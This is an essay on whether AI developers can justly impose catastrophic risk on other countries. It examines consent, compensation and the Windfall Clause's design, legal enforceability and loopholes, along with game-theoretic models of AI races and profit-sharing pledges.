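Nearly everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, a survey of the literature by the philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff (2012), begins with the difficulty this creates. If everyone had a right not to face any risk without agreeing to it, nobody could drive a car. The obvious alternative is to permit any risk whose benefits outweigh its harms overall, but this lets some people bear the danger while others get the benefits. Compensation seems to avoid both problems, since people can drive as long as they pay for the harm they do.

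Accident law mostly works by making people pay for harm after they cause it. The money goes to the actual victims, and the prospect of paying makes people careful. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that such a system does nothing for people who live in fear of a harm that never reaches them. Extinction poses a more basic problem, because no victims, heirs or courts would be left. A developer that expects no lawsuit after extinction has no financial reason to avoid it beyond its own survival.

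The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then pay for extreme danger while payment was still possible. This depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on courts recognising that they could easily have been catastrophes.

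Nobody can compensate a roofer after a fatal fall, so payment for that risk has to come in advance, as higher wages. Roofers accept this arrangement, so the finality of death doesn't by itself make advance payment meaningless. But a roofer can take another job, and the roofer's family can spend the money. A country exposed to extinction by somebody else's AI can't opt out of the risk, and extinction would leave nobody to spend the money.

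A promised share of AI profits isn't really advance payment either, because recipients collect only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, whereas insurance pays when the loss occurs. A real advance payment would have to come out of what the developer country has before the boom. In the two-group example, transferring a tenth of the developer's consumption before AI would raise consumption elsewhere by less than 3%.

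A defender of profit sharing can reply that this objection would also apply to ordinary gambles, which people often accept for the sake of the winnings. A lottery ticket has value even though it pays only the winner. If each person's expected gain outweighs their expected loss, everyone has a reason to welcome the gamble. That seems right as far as people's interests go, but it doesn't settle whether the developer may take the gamble for them. Buying someone a good lottery ticket with their own savings is still wrong if they never agreed.

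### Agreeing on behalf of other people

No company could ask eight billion people for permission, and if it needed all of them to agree, one refusal would stop it. In practice governments would have to agree for their citizens, as they already do for nuclear power stations and military alliances. The rulers who sign might keep the money while their citizens bear the danger. Evidence about how well officials know what their citizens want is limited and comes from easier settings. Terwel and ter Mors (2015) found that Dutch local authorities estimated citizens' views on compensation for carbon dioxide storage very accurately. Those officials answered to local voters in a rich democracy, so the finding is weak evidence about an unelected government negotiating over a sum larger than its national budget.

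Even an honest government that accepted the risk would overrule some of its people. Bostrom's surgery comparison implies that a seriously ill person of eighty may gain from haste, while a healthy person of twenty could lose sixty years of life. Paying everyone the same amount does not remove this difference. Governments make similar choices when they set speed limits, so a country can still consent despite the disagreement, but many of its people will not have agreed.

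Future people can't agree to a danger or receive a payment for it. One view is that extinction wrongs none of them, because people who never exist have no complaint. The opposite view is that their absence is most of what makes extinction bad. The Nevada residents were most concerned about the danger to later generations, which is at odds with the first view.

A government that claims to act as a trustee for future people has reason to delay AI, even though those people would inherit a richer world if all went well. Someone born two centuries from now would lose very little if AI arrived thirty years later, but would lose everything if it arrived now and killed everyone. That person would want the delay if it made AI even slightly safer. A trustee for future people would therefore refuse many bargains that a government counting only its present citizens would accept, and paying those citizens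 would not make the bargains acceptable to the trustee.

### Agreement under need

Jones's reasoning implies that poor people should accept more danger than rich people for the same proportional gain. This is uncomfortably close to the argument of a World Bank memo that Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist, signed in December 1991. The memo argued that rich countries should send more of their polluting industry to poor ones, partly because illness and death cause smaller losses of earnings where wages are low. Summers later said the memo was meant ironically. Many readers found the memo's conclusion repugnant, even though both sides would supposedly gain.

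Critics of such trades say that those who agree out of need do not agree freely. In 1988 officials in Guinea-Bissau agreed to bury toxic waste from Western companies for about $120 million a year, when the country's national product was about $150 million. A very poor government would find it hard to weigh an offer that large calmly. The government dropped the contract after an outcry.

The usual reply is that forbidding offers to desperate people worsens their options. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can take unfair advantage of someone and still leave both sides better off, in which case forbidding it may hurt the weaker party. Coercion is different because it threatens to make someone worse off than they are entitled to be. On this account, offering a poor country a generous payment is not coercive, and the country's poverty doesn't invalidate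 its agreement.

The reply works for toxic waste, where refusing leaves the country as it was, but much less well for AI that a developer will build whether or not the country agrees. A rational government would then take the money whatever it thought of the danger, so its signature shows only that it would rather be paid than not.

Governments have already decided that the consent of poorer states is not enough in one case, the export of hazardous waste. The Basel Convention of 1989 allows these exports only if the importing state agrees in writing. An amendment in force since 2019 bans them from a group of mostly rich countries to all others, even when the receiving government wants them, though it binds only the countries that have ratified it. No similar ban could protect anyone from an AI catastrophe, because the harm would cross borders without anything being exported.

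In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a standard that depends less on individual consent. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic can meet this test, since most people both benefit from cars and endanger others with them. But a few countries impose the risk of frontier AI, and the rest only bear it. A large transfer could make the arrangement work to everyone's advantage, but whether it would be equitable also depends on who decides how much risk to run.

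### A vote or a veto

Research on hazardous sites supports this. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1996), in *Fair siting procedures*, found that willingness to host an unwanted facility depended largely on its expected economic effects and perceived risk, but that residents were also more willing if they found the site-selection rules acceptable, which essentially meant fair. In three Swiss studies of hypothetical site selections for nuclear waste, Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues found that respondents ranked those with a fair process highest, while the distribution of burdens and benefits mattered little. If people judge AI in the same way, a scheme that offers a large share of the profits but no say may persuade fewer people than its cost would suggest.

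Some proposals for compensation give communities the right to refuse it. Kunreuther and Easterling propose settling safety standards before discussing compensation, and letting communities volunteer. For the most feared facilities, they recommend independent inspections and a local power to shut the site down. In another version of their nuclear waste paper, Bonev and colleagues found that combining payment with a local referendum could overcome opposition.

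A right to block a project would also change how a transfer affects the danger. In the two-group example, suppose a project carried a 15% risk of catastrophe and the non-developer countries could block it. The developer could win their agreement by giving up about 40% of its gain, or by cutting the risk to 6% and giving up only 10%. If those countries couldn't block the project, the developer would not need to do either.

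Giving every country a veto would cause the paralysis that Hayenhjelm and Wolff describe. If each of nearly 200 countries could stop frontier AI alone, the most cautious would decide for everyone, and any country could hold out for a larger payment. A majority vote avoids this but lets most countries impose the risk on the rest. Whether votes went by country or by population would also matter, since one vote per country would give Tuvalu as much say as India.

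Governments can also take vetoes away. Voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected the repository near Wolfenschiessen in 1995 and again in 2002, and nobody built it. Switzerland's Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 then ended the cantons' power to block such projects. A national referendum remained possible, but the people near a site would be a small minority of the voters. Countries offered a say over frontier AI would have to consider how long they could expect to keep it, as they would with a promise of money.

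## The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI firm would commit by contract, in advance, to give away a rising share of its profits once they reached a set fraction of world output. This could give even countries with no say over frontier AI a claim on its profits.

The idea comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page notes. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all humanity and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. A firm could honour the principle by keeping its profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and distributing everything above that evenly among everyone alive. Bostrom thought this would cost firms almost nothing, because hardly any could expect to reach the ceiling. If one did, everyone would share the proceeds, provided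 the firm kept its word. He suggested that states could make the same promise, for example by sharing any output above 90% of the world's total. The principle could start as a voluntary norm, and governments could later write it into laws and treaties.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out a plan for benefit sharing by private firms in enough detail to test it. They present it as a proposal for discussion and say they are not very confident that anyone should adopt it.

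### How much a firm would pay

The amount depends on a firm's yearly profit before income tax, measured as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets as an illustration. The dollar figures use the IMF's projection of $123.6 trillion for world output in 2026, as reported in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

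| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in 2026 dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $124 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $124 billion to $1.24 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.24 trillion to $12.4 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.4 trillion | 50% |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of world output would make about $2.47 trillion a year. It would owe nothing on the first $124 billion, 1% of the next $1.11 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $1.24 trillion. That comes to $258 billion, or 0.209% of world output and about a tenth of the firm's profit.

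A company owes its first payment when its yearly profit passes about $124 billion, and the leading AI laboratories are far below that. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *The Next Web*'s *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Neither would owe anything even if all its revenue were profit, because at that rate the two companies' combined revenue would be $108 billion a year, which is below the threshold for a single company.

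Small payments would start well before the large ones. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe about $760 million. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause this way so that firms would get used to paying, and recipients would get used to spending the money, while little was at stake.

Even the $258 billion payment would hardly change the risk that other countries would accept. Shared among eight billion people, it comes to about $32 each. In the two-group example, people outside the developer country consume $6,000 a year, so $32 would raise their consumption by about 0.5% and their risk cutoff by about a tenth of a percentage point.

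The clause would matter in a much larger boom. In that example, the developer country's gain is about 65% of world output after the boom. If one signatory earned all of that gain as profit and paid other countries under these brackets, it would hand over 45% of the gain, and those countries' cutoff would rise to about 16%. But the brackets apply to each firm separately, so if ten signatories split the same profit equally, none would reach the 50% bracket. Together they would hand over only 17% of the gain, and the cutoff would be about 9%. The clause would not cover any part of the gain that went to workers or customers instead of shareholders.

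O'Keefe and colleagues also consider basing payments on a firm's stock-market value, which the firm could not easily push down without upsetting its shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in years when it made no profit. The choice between market value and profit would matter a lot for Anthropic. Investors valued it at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. That is about 0.8% of world output, yet the company made an operating loss in the third quarter.

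### Whether directors may sign it

Company directors have a duty to act in the company's interest, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the suit would fail in Delaware, the legal home of many large American corporations. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its courts follow the business judgment rule, under which judges largely defer to directors and accept even goodwill as a benefit to the company. Directors could argue that the promise improves relations with customers and governments and helps recruit researchers who prefer to work for a responsible firm.

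A gift must also be reasonable. Delaware courts take guidance from the tax rules, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on this point, the court approved a settlement that included gifts to a museum. One side valued the gifts at 7% of the company's net income, and the other at 15% to 17%.

The clause could require much more than that, but O'Keefe and colleagues say that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing. Their example is a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, these payments have an expected cost of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave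 Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. The options were probably reasonable pay at the time, even though they look absurd in hindsight.

This defence gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the same payments had a 20% chance of beginning in ten years, instead of a 1% chance of beginning in 41, the same method would give an expected cost of about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that time was short, because a firm with a clear prospect of enormous profits would be less willing to sign. It would also have more trouble defending the decision to sign in court.

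Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must pursue a social good as well as profit. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, their directors could defend an expensive promise on social as well as commercial grounds.

The legal analysis for China, the other main country developing AI, is only preliminary, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that none of them is an expert on Chinese law. China's Company Law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", which seems to favour a Windfall Clause, but nobody can enforce that provision.

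### Making the promise binding

The firm would sign its contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. American courts usually enforce a contract only if each side gives the other something. The distributor could meet this requirement by agreeing to set up aid programmes and publicise the firm's generosity. Even if it gave nothing, promissory estoppel lets courts enforce promises that other people could be expected to rely on. The standard American summary of contract law extends this to charitable pledges without proof that anyone relied on them. California and New York require such proof, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor would be enough to show reliance.

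Shareholders would also have limited time to object. Under Delaware law they generally have three years from the signing to challenge a breach of directors' duties, and later payments do not restart that period. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986. They argued that each year of the contract was a new wrong, but the court disagreed. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, which the distributor would normally be. If the firm signed early enough, its shareholders would probably lose their chance to stop the payments before any large ones fell due.

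### Who would receive the money

Bostrom's version would have paid every person equally. O'Keefe and colleagues treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default but leave the matter open, noting that politics might interfere. A firm could therefore sign a Windfall Clause that paid only for retraining workers at home. O'Keefe and colleagues also don't settle whether to give every country the same amount, give every person the same amount, or put poorer countries first.

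"The Windfall Clause" outlines three possible ways to distribute the money. The first is a fund whose experts would pay for whatever projects most improved human welfare. Most of the money would probably go to very poor countries, where aid achieves most per dollar, although the contract could guarantee every country a minimum. Experts could not approve grants that mainly helped their own country or the one hosting the fund. The second is a Windfall Trust, with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. The third is a fund that would finance the use of AI for the UN's development goals. A board that might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would oversee it.

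In the two-group example, equal payments per person would send 96% of the money to non-developer countries, because 96% of people live there. A fund for the most cost-effective projects could send them an even larger share. But middle-income countries might get very little from such a fund, and their governments would have no reason to accept more risk for money that went elsewhere.

None of these arrangements would give other countries a say in how much danger the firm creates. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause shares profits but leaves control of the AI in private hands. If a firm pays in shares, they recommend non-voting shares to avoid legal complications. The clause might still affect safety indirectly by reducing what a firm gains by winning an AI race.

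### Weak remedies for a broken promise

John Bridge's *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that a firm could probably break the contract cheaply under English law. If so, the contract would do little for the recipients. Bridge was a law student at the time, shelved the project in 2023, and recommends asking an experienced barrister to check the analysis.

Courts usually respond to a broken contract by awarding damages, money to make up for the loss. English judges value an uncertain loss by how likely it was, but ignore any chance they consider "remote speculation". If a firm broke the contract before its profits arrived, the distributor would have to persuade a judge that the firm had been about to earn more than 1% of world output. The evidence would be highly technical, and the firm would hold most of it.

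The alternative is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. Courts may refuse it if they think damages would be enough, which is likely when the promise is to pay money. They won't grant it when the firm received nothing in return for its promise, or when the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent third party.

Bridge concludes that a firm would often profit from breaking the promise. In his example, a firm that keeps it gives up 10% of its profits for certain, while a firm that breaks it pays at most the same amount plus legal fees if it loses in court, and nothing if it wins. Keeping the promise would be cheaper only if the firm were almost sure to lose. Bridge acknowledges that this leaves out the damage to the firm's reputation and the possibility that its managers want to keep their word. The problem also mostly concerns firms that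 break the contract early, because no judge could call windfall profits speculative if a firm had already published them and then refused to pay.

Bridge's argument also conflicts with the American argument that directors may promise so much because a windfall is very unlikely. The distributor can claim damages only if losing the windfall was more than a remote possibility, so a firm accused of breaking the contract could cite its own reasons for signing to argue that the loss was too remote.

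Bridge suggests several fixes. The contract could name a panel of experts to decide what the lost payments were worth, but the firm would want sceptics on the panel and would know more about its own systems than the panel did. The two sides could also agree in writing that a windfall is not remote speculation, but a court might strike this out as a penalty, since the firm could owe billions over something that might never have happened. The most promising fix is probably for the firm to promise a special class of shares. English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something unique than to pay money, and the distributor would own part of the company before the profits arrived.

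### Moving the profits elsewhere

A firm could follow the wording of the contract and still avoid paying by having another company earn the windfall, most easily by booking the profits in a subsidiary. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause could bind the parent company and count the profits of every company in the group, wherever it earns them. Paying the money to shareholders first would also fail, because a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, which would include the windfall payment.

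Selling the AI to a firm that has not signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale should make no difference, because the price would count as profit. If the AI is worth $3 trillion to the signatory and sells for $3 trillion, the clause applies to the proceeds, so the shareholders gain nothing by selling.

This works only if the sale price reflects what the AI will eventually earn. Bridge describes a large shareholder who privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder has the company sell the division early to a new owner in return for shares in that owner, which the company passes on to its existing shareholders. These shareholders keep their claim on the future profits, but the company that signed the clause has sold the division before anyone else recognised its value. At a price of $100 billion, the sale itself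 would trigger no payment. To undo it, the distributor would have to prove what the division was really worth and that both companies had acted in bad faith.

A firm might also dilute the promise. Investors could prefer companies that have not signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggested letting holders of new shares claim windfall profits before the recipients do. A former equity analyst writing as Larks pointed out a loophole in the comments on O'Keefe's *FHI Report* (2020), a summary of the proposal. If new shares were exempt, a start-up could sell more of them at every funding round until the promise covered about 1% of the company, and then buy back that 1%. O'Keefe answered that the firm could issue special shares when it signed, when they would be nearly worthless, and place them in a trust. This is close to Bridge's fix, and both suit a promise of ownership better than a promise of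 later payments.

Larks also objected that the clause would discourage investment. A project returning 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% windfall payment. The 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of world output. In the 20% bracket, the same project would still return 11%. O'Keefe accepted that some investment would be lost but judged the benefits worth it.

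### A firm too powerful to sue, or a government that takes the money first

Any firm that owed a large payment would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It might have better lawyers than the distributor, perhaps AI lawyers, and enough money to bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcing their judgments, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They accept that these measures would not be enough if the rule of law broke down. Access to the AI would also depend on the firm sharing its strongest legal advantage with its opponent during a dispute.

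The firm's home government may be a greater danger to other countries than the firm is. A private contract can't stop the government from raising taxes. In the top bracket, a 50% tax on top of the 50% windfall payment would leave shareholders nothing from each extra dollar of profit, unless the firm could deduct one from the other. The firm would then press for relief, and a government forced to choose between its own voters and foreign recipients would probably cut the foreign payment.

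O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively propose that a well-designed, widely accepted global tax should replace the clause, but that a poorly designed national tax should not. An independent body would decide whether a given tax qualified. Its decision could settle what the firm owes the distributor, but no such body could overrule the government of a developer country.

Proponents of the clause also expect it to make governments less likely to seize a firm, because other countries would stand to lose money and would protest. An earlier case gives limited support to the idea that firms share windfalls for protection. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million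 in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

The threat of seizure greatly reduces the value of the promise. For the single signatory that would hand over 45% of the developer country's gain, the highest risk other countries would accept would fall from about 16% to 9% if they saw a 50% chance that the home government would take the money first. Better drafting could close some of the loopholes in the contract but would do little to prevent seizure, so a promise by the firm alone is much weaker than one that its government has also made.

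### No known signatories

As of early December 2026, no AI laboratory is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, a related idea, but that cap was part of its own corporate structure.

The most similar recent promise is a fund that Anthropic announced shortly before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Like the Windfall Clause, the fund could receive a larger share of a more successful company. It would also get its first shares long before Anthropic's profits could reach $124 billion, and investors in the public offering could learn of the plan before buying.

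But the additions are at the board's discretion, and Anthropic owns the fund outright, whereas a Windfall Clause would give an outside distributor the right to sue. The fund is a limited liability company, which can pay individuals but must disclose less than a charitable foundation and has no minimum rate of giving. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was more a statement of intent than "an act now". Anthropic has said the fund might make large donations to charities and direct payments to "specific populations". It has not named a country, though American-style job losses would be a natural candidate for support. As of 21 October, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026),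 so a non-developer country could not yet count on receiving any money.

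## Whether sharing the prize makes developers more careful

A promise to share the gains could also lower the danger itself, if it changes how developers behave beforehand. A developer that fears losing a race may skip safety work to save time. If the winner had to give away much of its prize, a developer would lose less by finishing second and have less reason to skip that work. Several formal models support this idea. The size of the effect depends on who gets the money, and paying non-developer countries is generally less effective than paying the rival.

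### A race in which caution costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, which measures how fast it could go without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

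Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5. To catch a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − 0.25, and its expected payoff from winning would also be s − 0.25. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × s. The two payoffs are equal when s is 0.5. If the leader were any safer, the second team would overtake it, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster. If enmity were 0.25, the same lead would allow full safety.

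With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the average risk of disaster is about 23%. With five teams it is 45%, because the top two are usually closer in capability.

The risk also depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. By the same formulas, two teams that knew only their own capabilities would run a 19% risk, while teams that knew neither team's would take full precautions. This gives only limited support for secrecy, because the teams in this model choose their safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, and find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

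Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams into joint projects. Sharing the profits could also reduce it.

### Adding a pledge to the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to this model. The winner gives away a share t of its prize. A second number, d, measures how bad the donation looks to the firms, on the same scale as enmity. It is 0 if they like the donation as much as keeping the money, and 1 if they think it as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies enmity by

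**(1 − t) ÷ (1 − t × d)**

The numerator is the part of the prize that still depends on who wins. The denominator is the value of a safe victory to the winner, including the value it places on the donation. The more the firms value the donation, the more each of them has to lose from a disaster, whether or not it is ahead.

Bova and colleagues' standard case has two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5. With d at 0.2, their equations give these results:

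| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 21.2% | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13.2% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 7.2% | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Small pledges to share profit reduce the risk only slightly. The illustrative Windfall Clause would take about a tenth of the profit of a firm earning 2% of world output, and sharing a tenth lowers the risk by less than two percentage points.

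The last column shows why firms might sign. It gives the payoff each firm expects before it knows how capable it will be. If firms pledge everything, there is no disaster and each gets 1 − d whoever wins. Without a pledge, each expects 0.58, so a full pledge leaves them better off if d is below about 0.4. This limit is higher in more dangerous races, about 0.67 with five firms, because the pledge removes a larger risk of disaster.

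If d were 0.6, a 50% pledge would still cut the risk to 17%, but each firm's expected payoff would fall to 0.48, so firms would refuse to sign. Firms will sign only if they like the recipients well enough, so they would probably want to help choose who gets the money.

Even a developer that doesn't care about the recipients could have a fairly low d, because a disaster would also destroy what it already has. In the two-group example, this developer's d would equal the developer country's risk cutoff, about 0.28, because both are the gain from AI divided by welfare if AI succeeds.

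The 65% transfer that equalized the countries' risk cutoffs in that example would reduce the developer's welfare gain by only 38%, because the developer gives up the consumption it values least. With t at 0.38 and d at 0.28, the risk in the standard case falls from 23% to 16%, a reduction of less than a third.

### Whether firms would sign, and then pay

A firm benefits from its rivals' caution whether or not it has agreed to be cautious itself. Bova and colleagues therefore propose a contract that takes effect only if every competitor joins. This stops firms from free riding, but a single refusal prevents the contract from taking effect.

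Caution by one laboratory reduces risk much less than caution by all of them. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, a common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one laboratory slows to the pace set by that rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%.

Firms might also try to leave the pledge once they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues think this is unlikely and call an early pledge credible, because firms often have even more reason to want a pledge when they know each other's capabilities. For example, the leader with a lead of 0.25 had to run a 50% risk. If d is 0.2, a pledge of about 56% would let it take full precautions and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.89.

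A leader that is further ahead has less reason to stay. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it can take full precautions without the pledge, so the pledge costs it money and adds no safety. If it has pledged everything and d is 0.2, it would rather have no pledge whenever its lead is above 0.4. In the standard case, this happens 64% of the time.

Releasing those leaders from the pledge would do little harm to safety, because a leader that far ahead is nearly safe without it. The average risk of disaster would still be below 1%. But the recipients would lose their money in almost two-thirds of cases. The pledge is therefore more credible as a way to make firms careful than as a source of income for other countries.

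The model assumes that the winner pays what it pledged, even though paying no longer improves safety once the AI has succeeded. If all the firms saw only a 50% chance of payment, a pledge of the whole prize would have the same effect as a pledge of half the prize that was certain to be paid, and the risk would be 13% instead of zero. The pledge improves safety only if the developer's rivals believe it, and it raises other countries' risk cutoffs only if the recipients believe it.

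### Shrinking the prize, or shrinking everything

Gan's model also suggests which gains a pledge should cover. Half of the industry's value at the end of the race is a prize that goes to one laboratory, and the rest is the laboratories' ordinary businesses. When Gan lowers the prize's share from a half to a quarter, the laboratories put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If arriving early did not help a laboratory win the prize, the chance would be 12%.

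To make the prize that small, the winner would have to give away two-thirds of it while keeping its ordinary business. Pledging the same percentage of everything, including the ordinary business, would not slow the race at all in this model, because it would reduce what a laboratory gains from speed and what it loses in a catastrophe by the same proportion. A clause that applies only to enormous profits should therefore do more for safety than a pledge of a flat 5% of a company's shares, even if both cost the company the same amount.

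### Two rival countries

Bova and colleagues do not study pledges across borders or competitors other than firms, which they leave to future work. Governments may be harder than firms to reassure with money, because they fear domination as well as lost income. Two recent models of rival countries differ on whether the danger itself restrains governments.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states decide when to deploy a powerful AI. The leader pays the cost of deployment and takes most of the AI's value if it is safe. The follower gets a share S, which the paper expects to be close to zero. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same ruin. A state deploys as soon as leading is better than following, which happens when the value of the AI reaches

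**cost of deployment ÷ ((1 − 2S) × probability that the AI is safe)**

The damage from ruin does not appear in this formula because a state that holds back expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous AI, so it faces the same risk of ruin either way.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, ruin would mean a loss of 100 for each state, and the AI has an 85% chance of being safe. With S at zero, the states race to deploy once the AI is worth 1.2. Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the AI is worth more than 18.8, and a planner acting for both states would wait until it is worth 36.5. The paper calls the range in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

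Sharing closes this gap if the rival's share is at least

**expected ruin ÷ (cost of deployment + 2 × expected ruin)**

Expected ruin is 15 here, so the share is 15 ÷ 31, or about 48%. The share approaches half as the possible ruin gets worse. Smaller shares achieve little. For example, giving the rival a quarter of the value only raises the point at which states deploy from 1.2 to 2.4.

The paper suggests a windfall clause for sharing with the rival, but the clause O'Keefe and colleagues designed would pay humanity in general. The model can include payments to third countries if 2S is replaced with the share they receive. A payment to the rival counts double because it makes winning less attractive and losing less painful, while a payment to a third country only does the first. The winner would therefore have to give third countries about 97% of the AI's value to have the same effect as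 giving the rival 48%.

Sharing the prize also can't remove what the paper calls the saviour premium. A state may believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, and so race to prevent a disaster. If ruin counts as a loss of 100, a state that thinks its AI is one percentage point less likely to cause ruin expects to gain 1 by going first. That gain covers the cost of deployment, so the state would race even if it kept none of the prize.

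### When pausing reduces the danger

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives each of two states a choice between pausing, which is safe, and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but adds a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does win. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. Holding back now makes catastrophe less likely, so the size of C affects what the states do. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when C is at least

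**W × (1 − e^(−B)) × L ÷ 0.15 − 1**

Here L is the state's chance of losing when it and its rival make the same choice. B, which measures how much racing helps, is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build the AI. If the rival races, the state pauses only above a higher threshold, found by replacing (1 − e^(−B)) with 0.85 × (e^B − 1).

For equally capable states with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage (W) of 1, an agreement to pause is stable when C is above 1.6, and pausing is best whatever the rival does when C is above 8.9. Between these values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9.

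The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If one state has a small lead of 0.1, it will keep an agreement to pause when C is above 0.4, but its rival will keep it only when C is above 2.8. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly reports that human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

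Neither model includes third countries, but we can represent giving them a share by reducing the winner's payoff. For equally capable states, the table compares giving a quarter of the prize to the rival with giving it to third countries. Higher numbers mean a safer world in the first row, and lower numbers mean a safer world in the other rows.

| | No sharing | A quarter to the rival | A quarter to third countries |
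|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption*: value of AI at which states deploy | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| *Are we Doomed*: cost of catastrophe above which an agreement to pause is stable | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| *Are we Doomed*: cost of catastrophe above which pausing is always best | 8.9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

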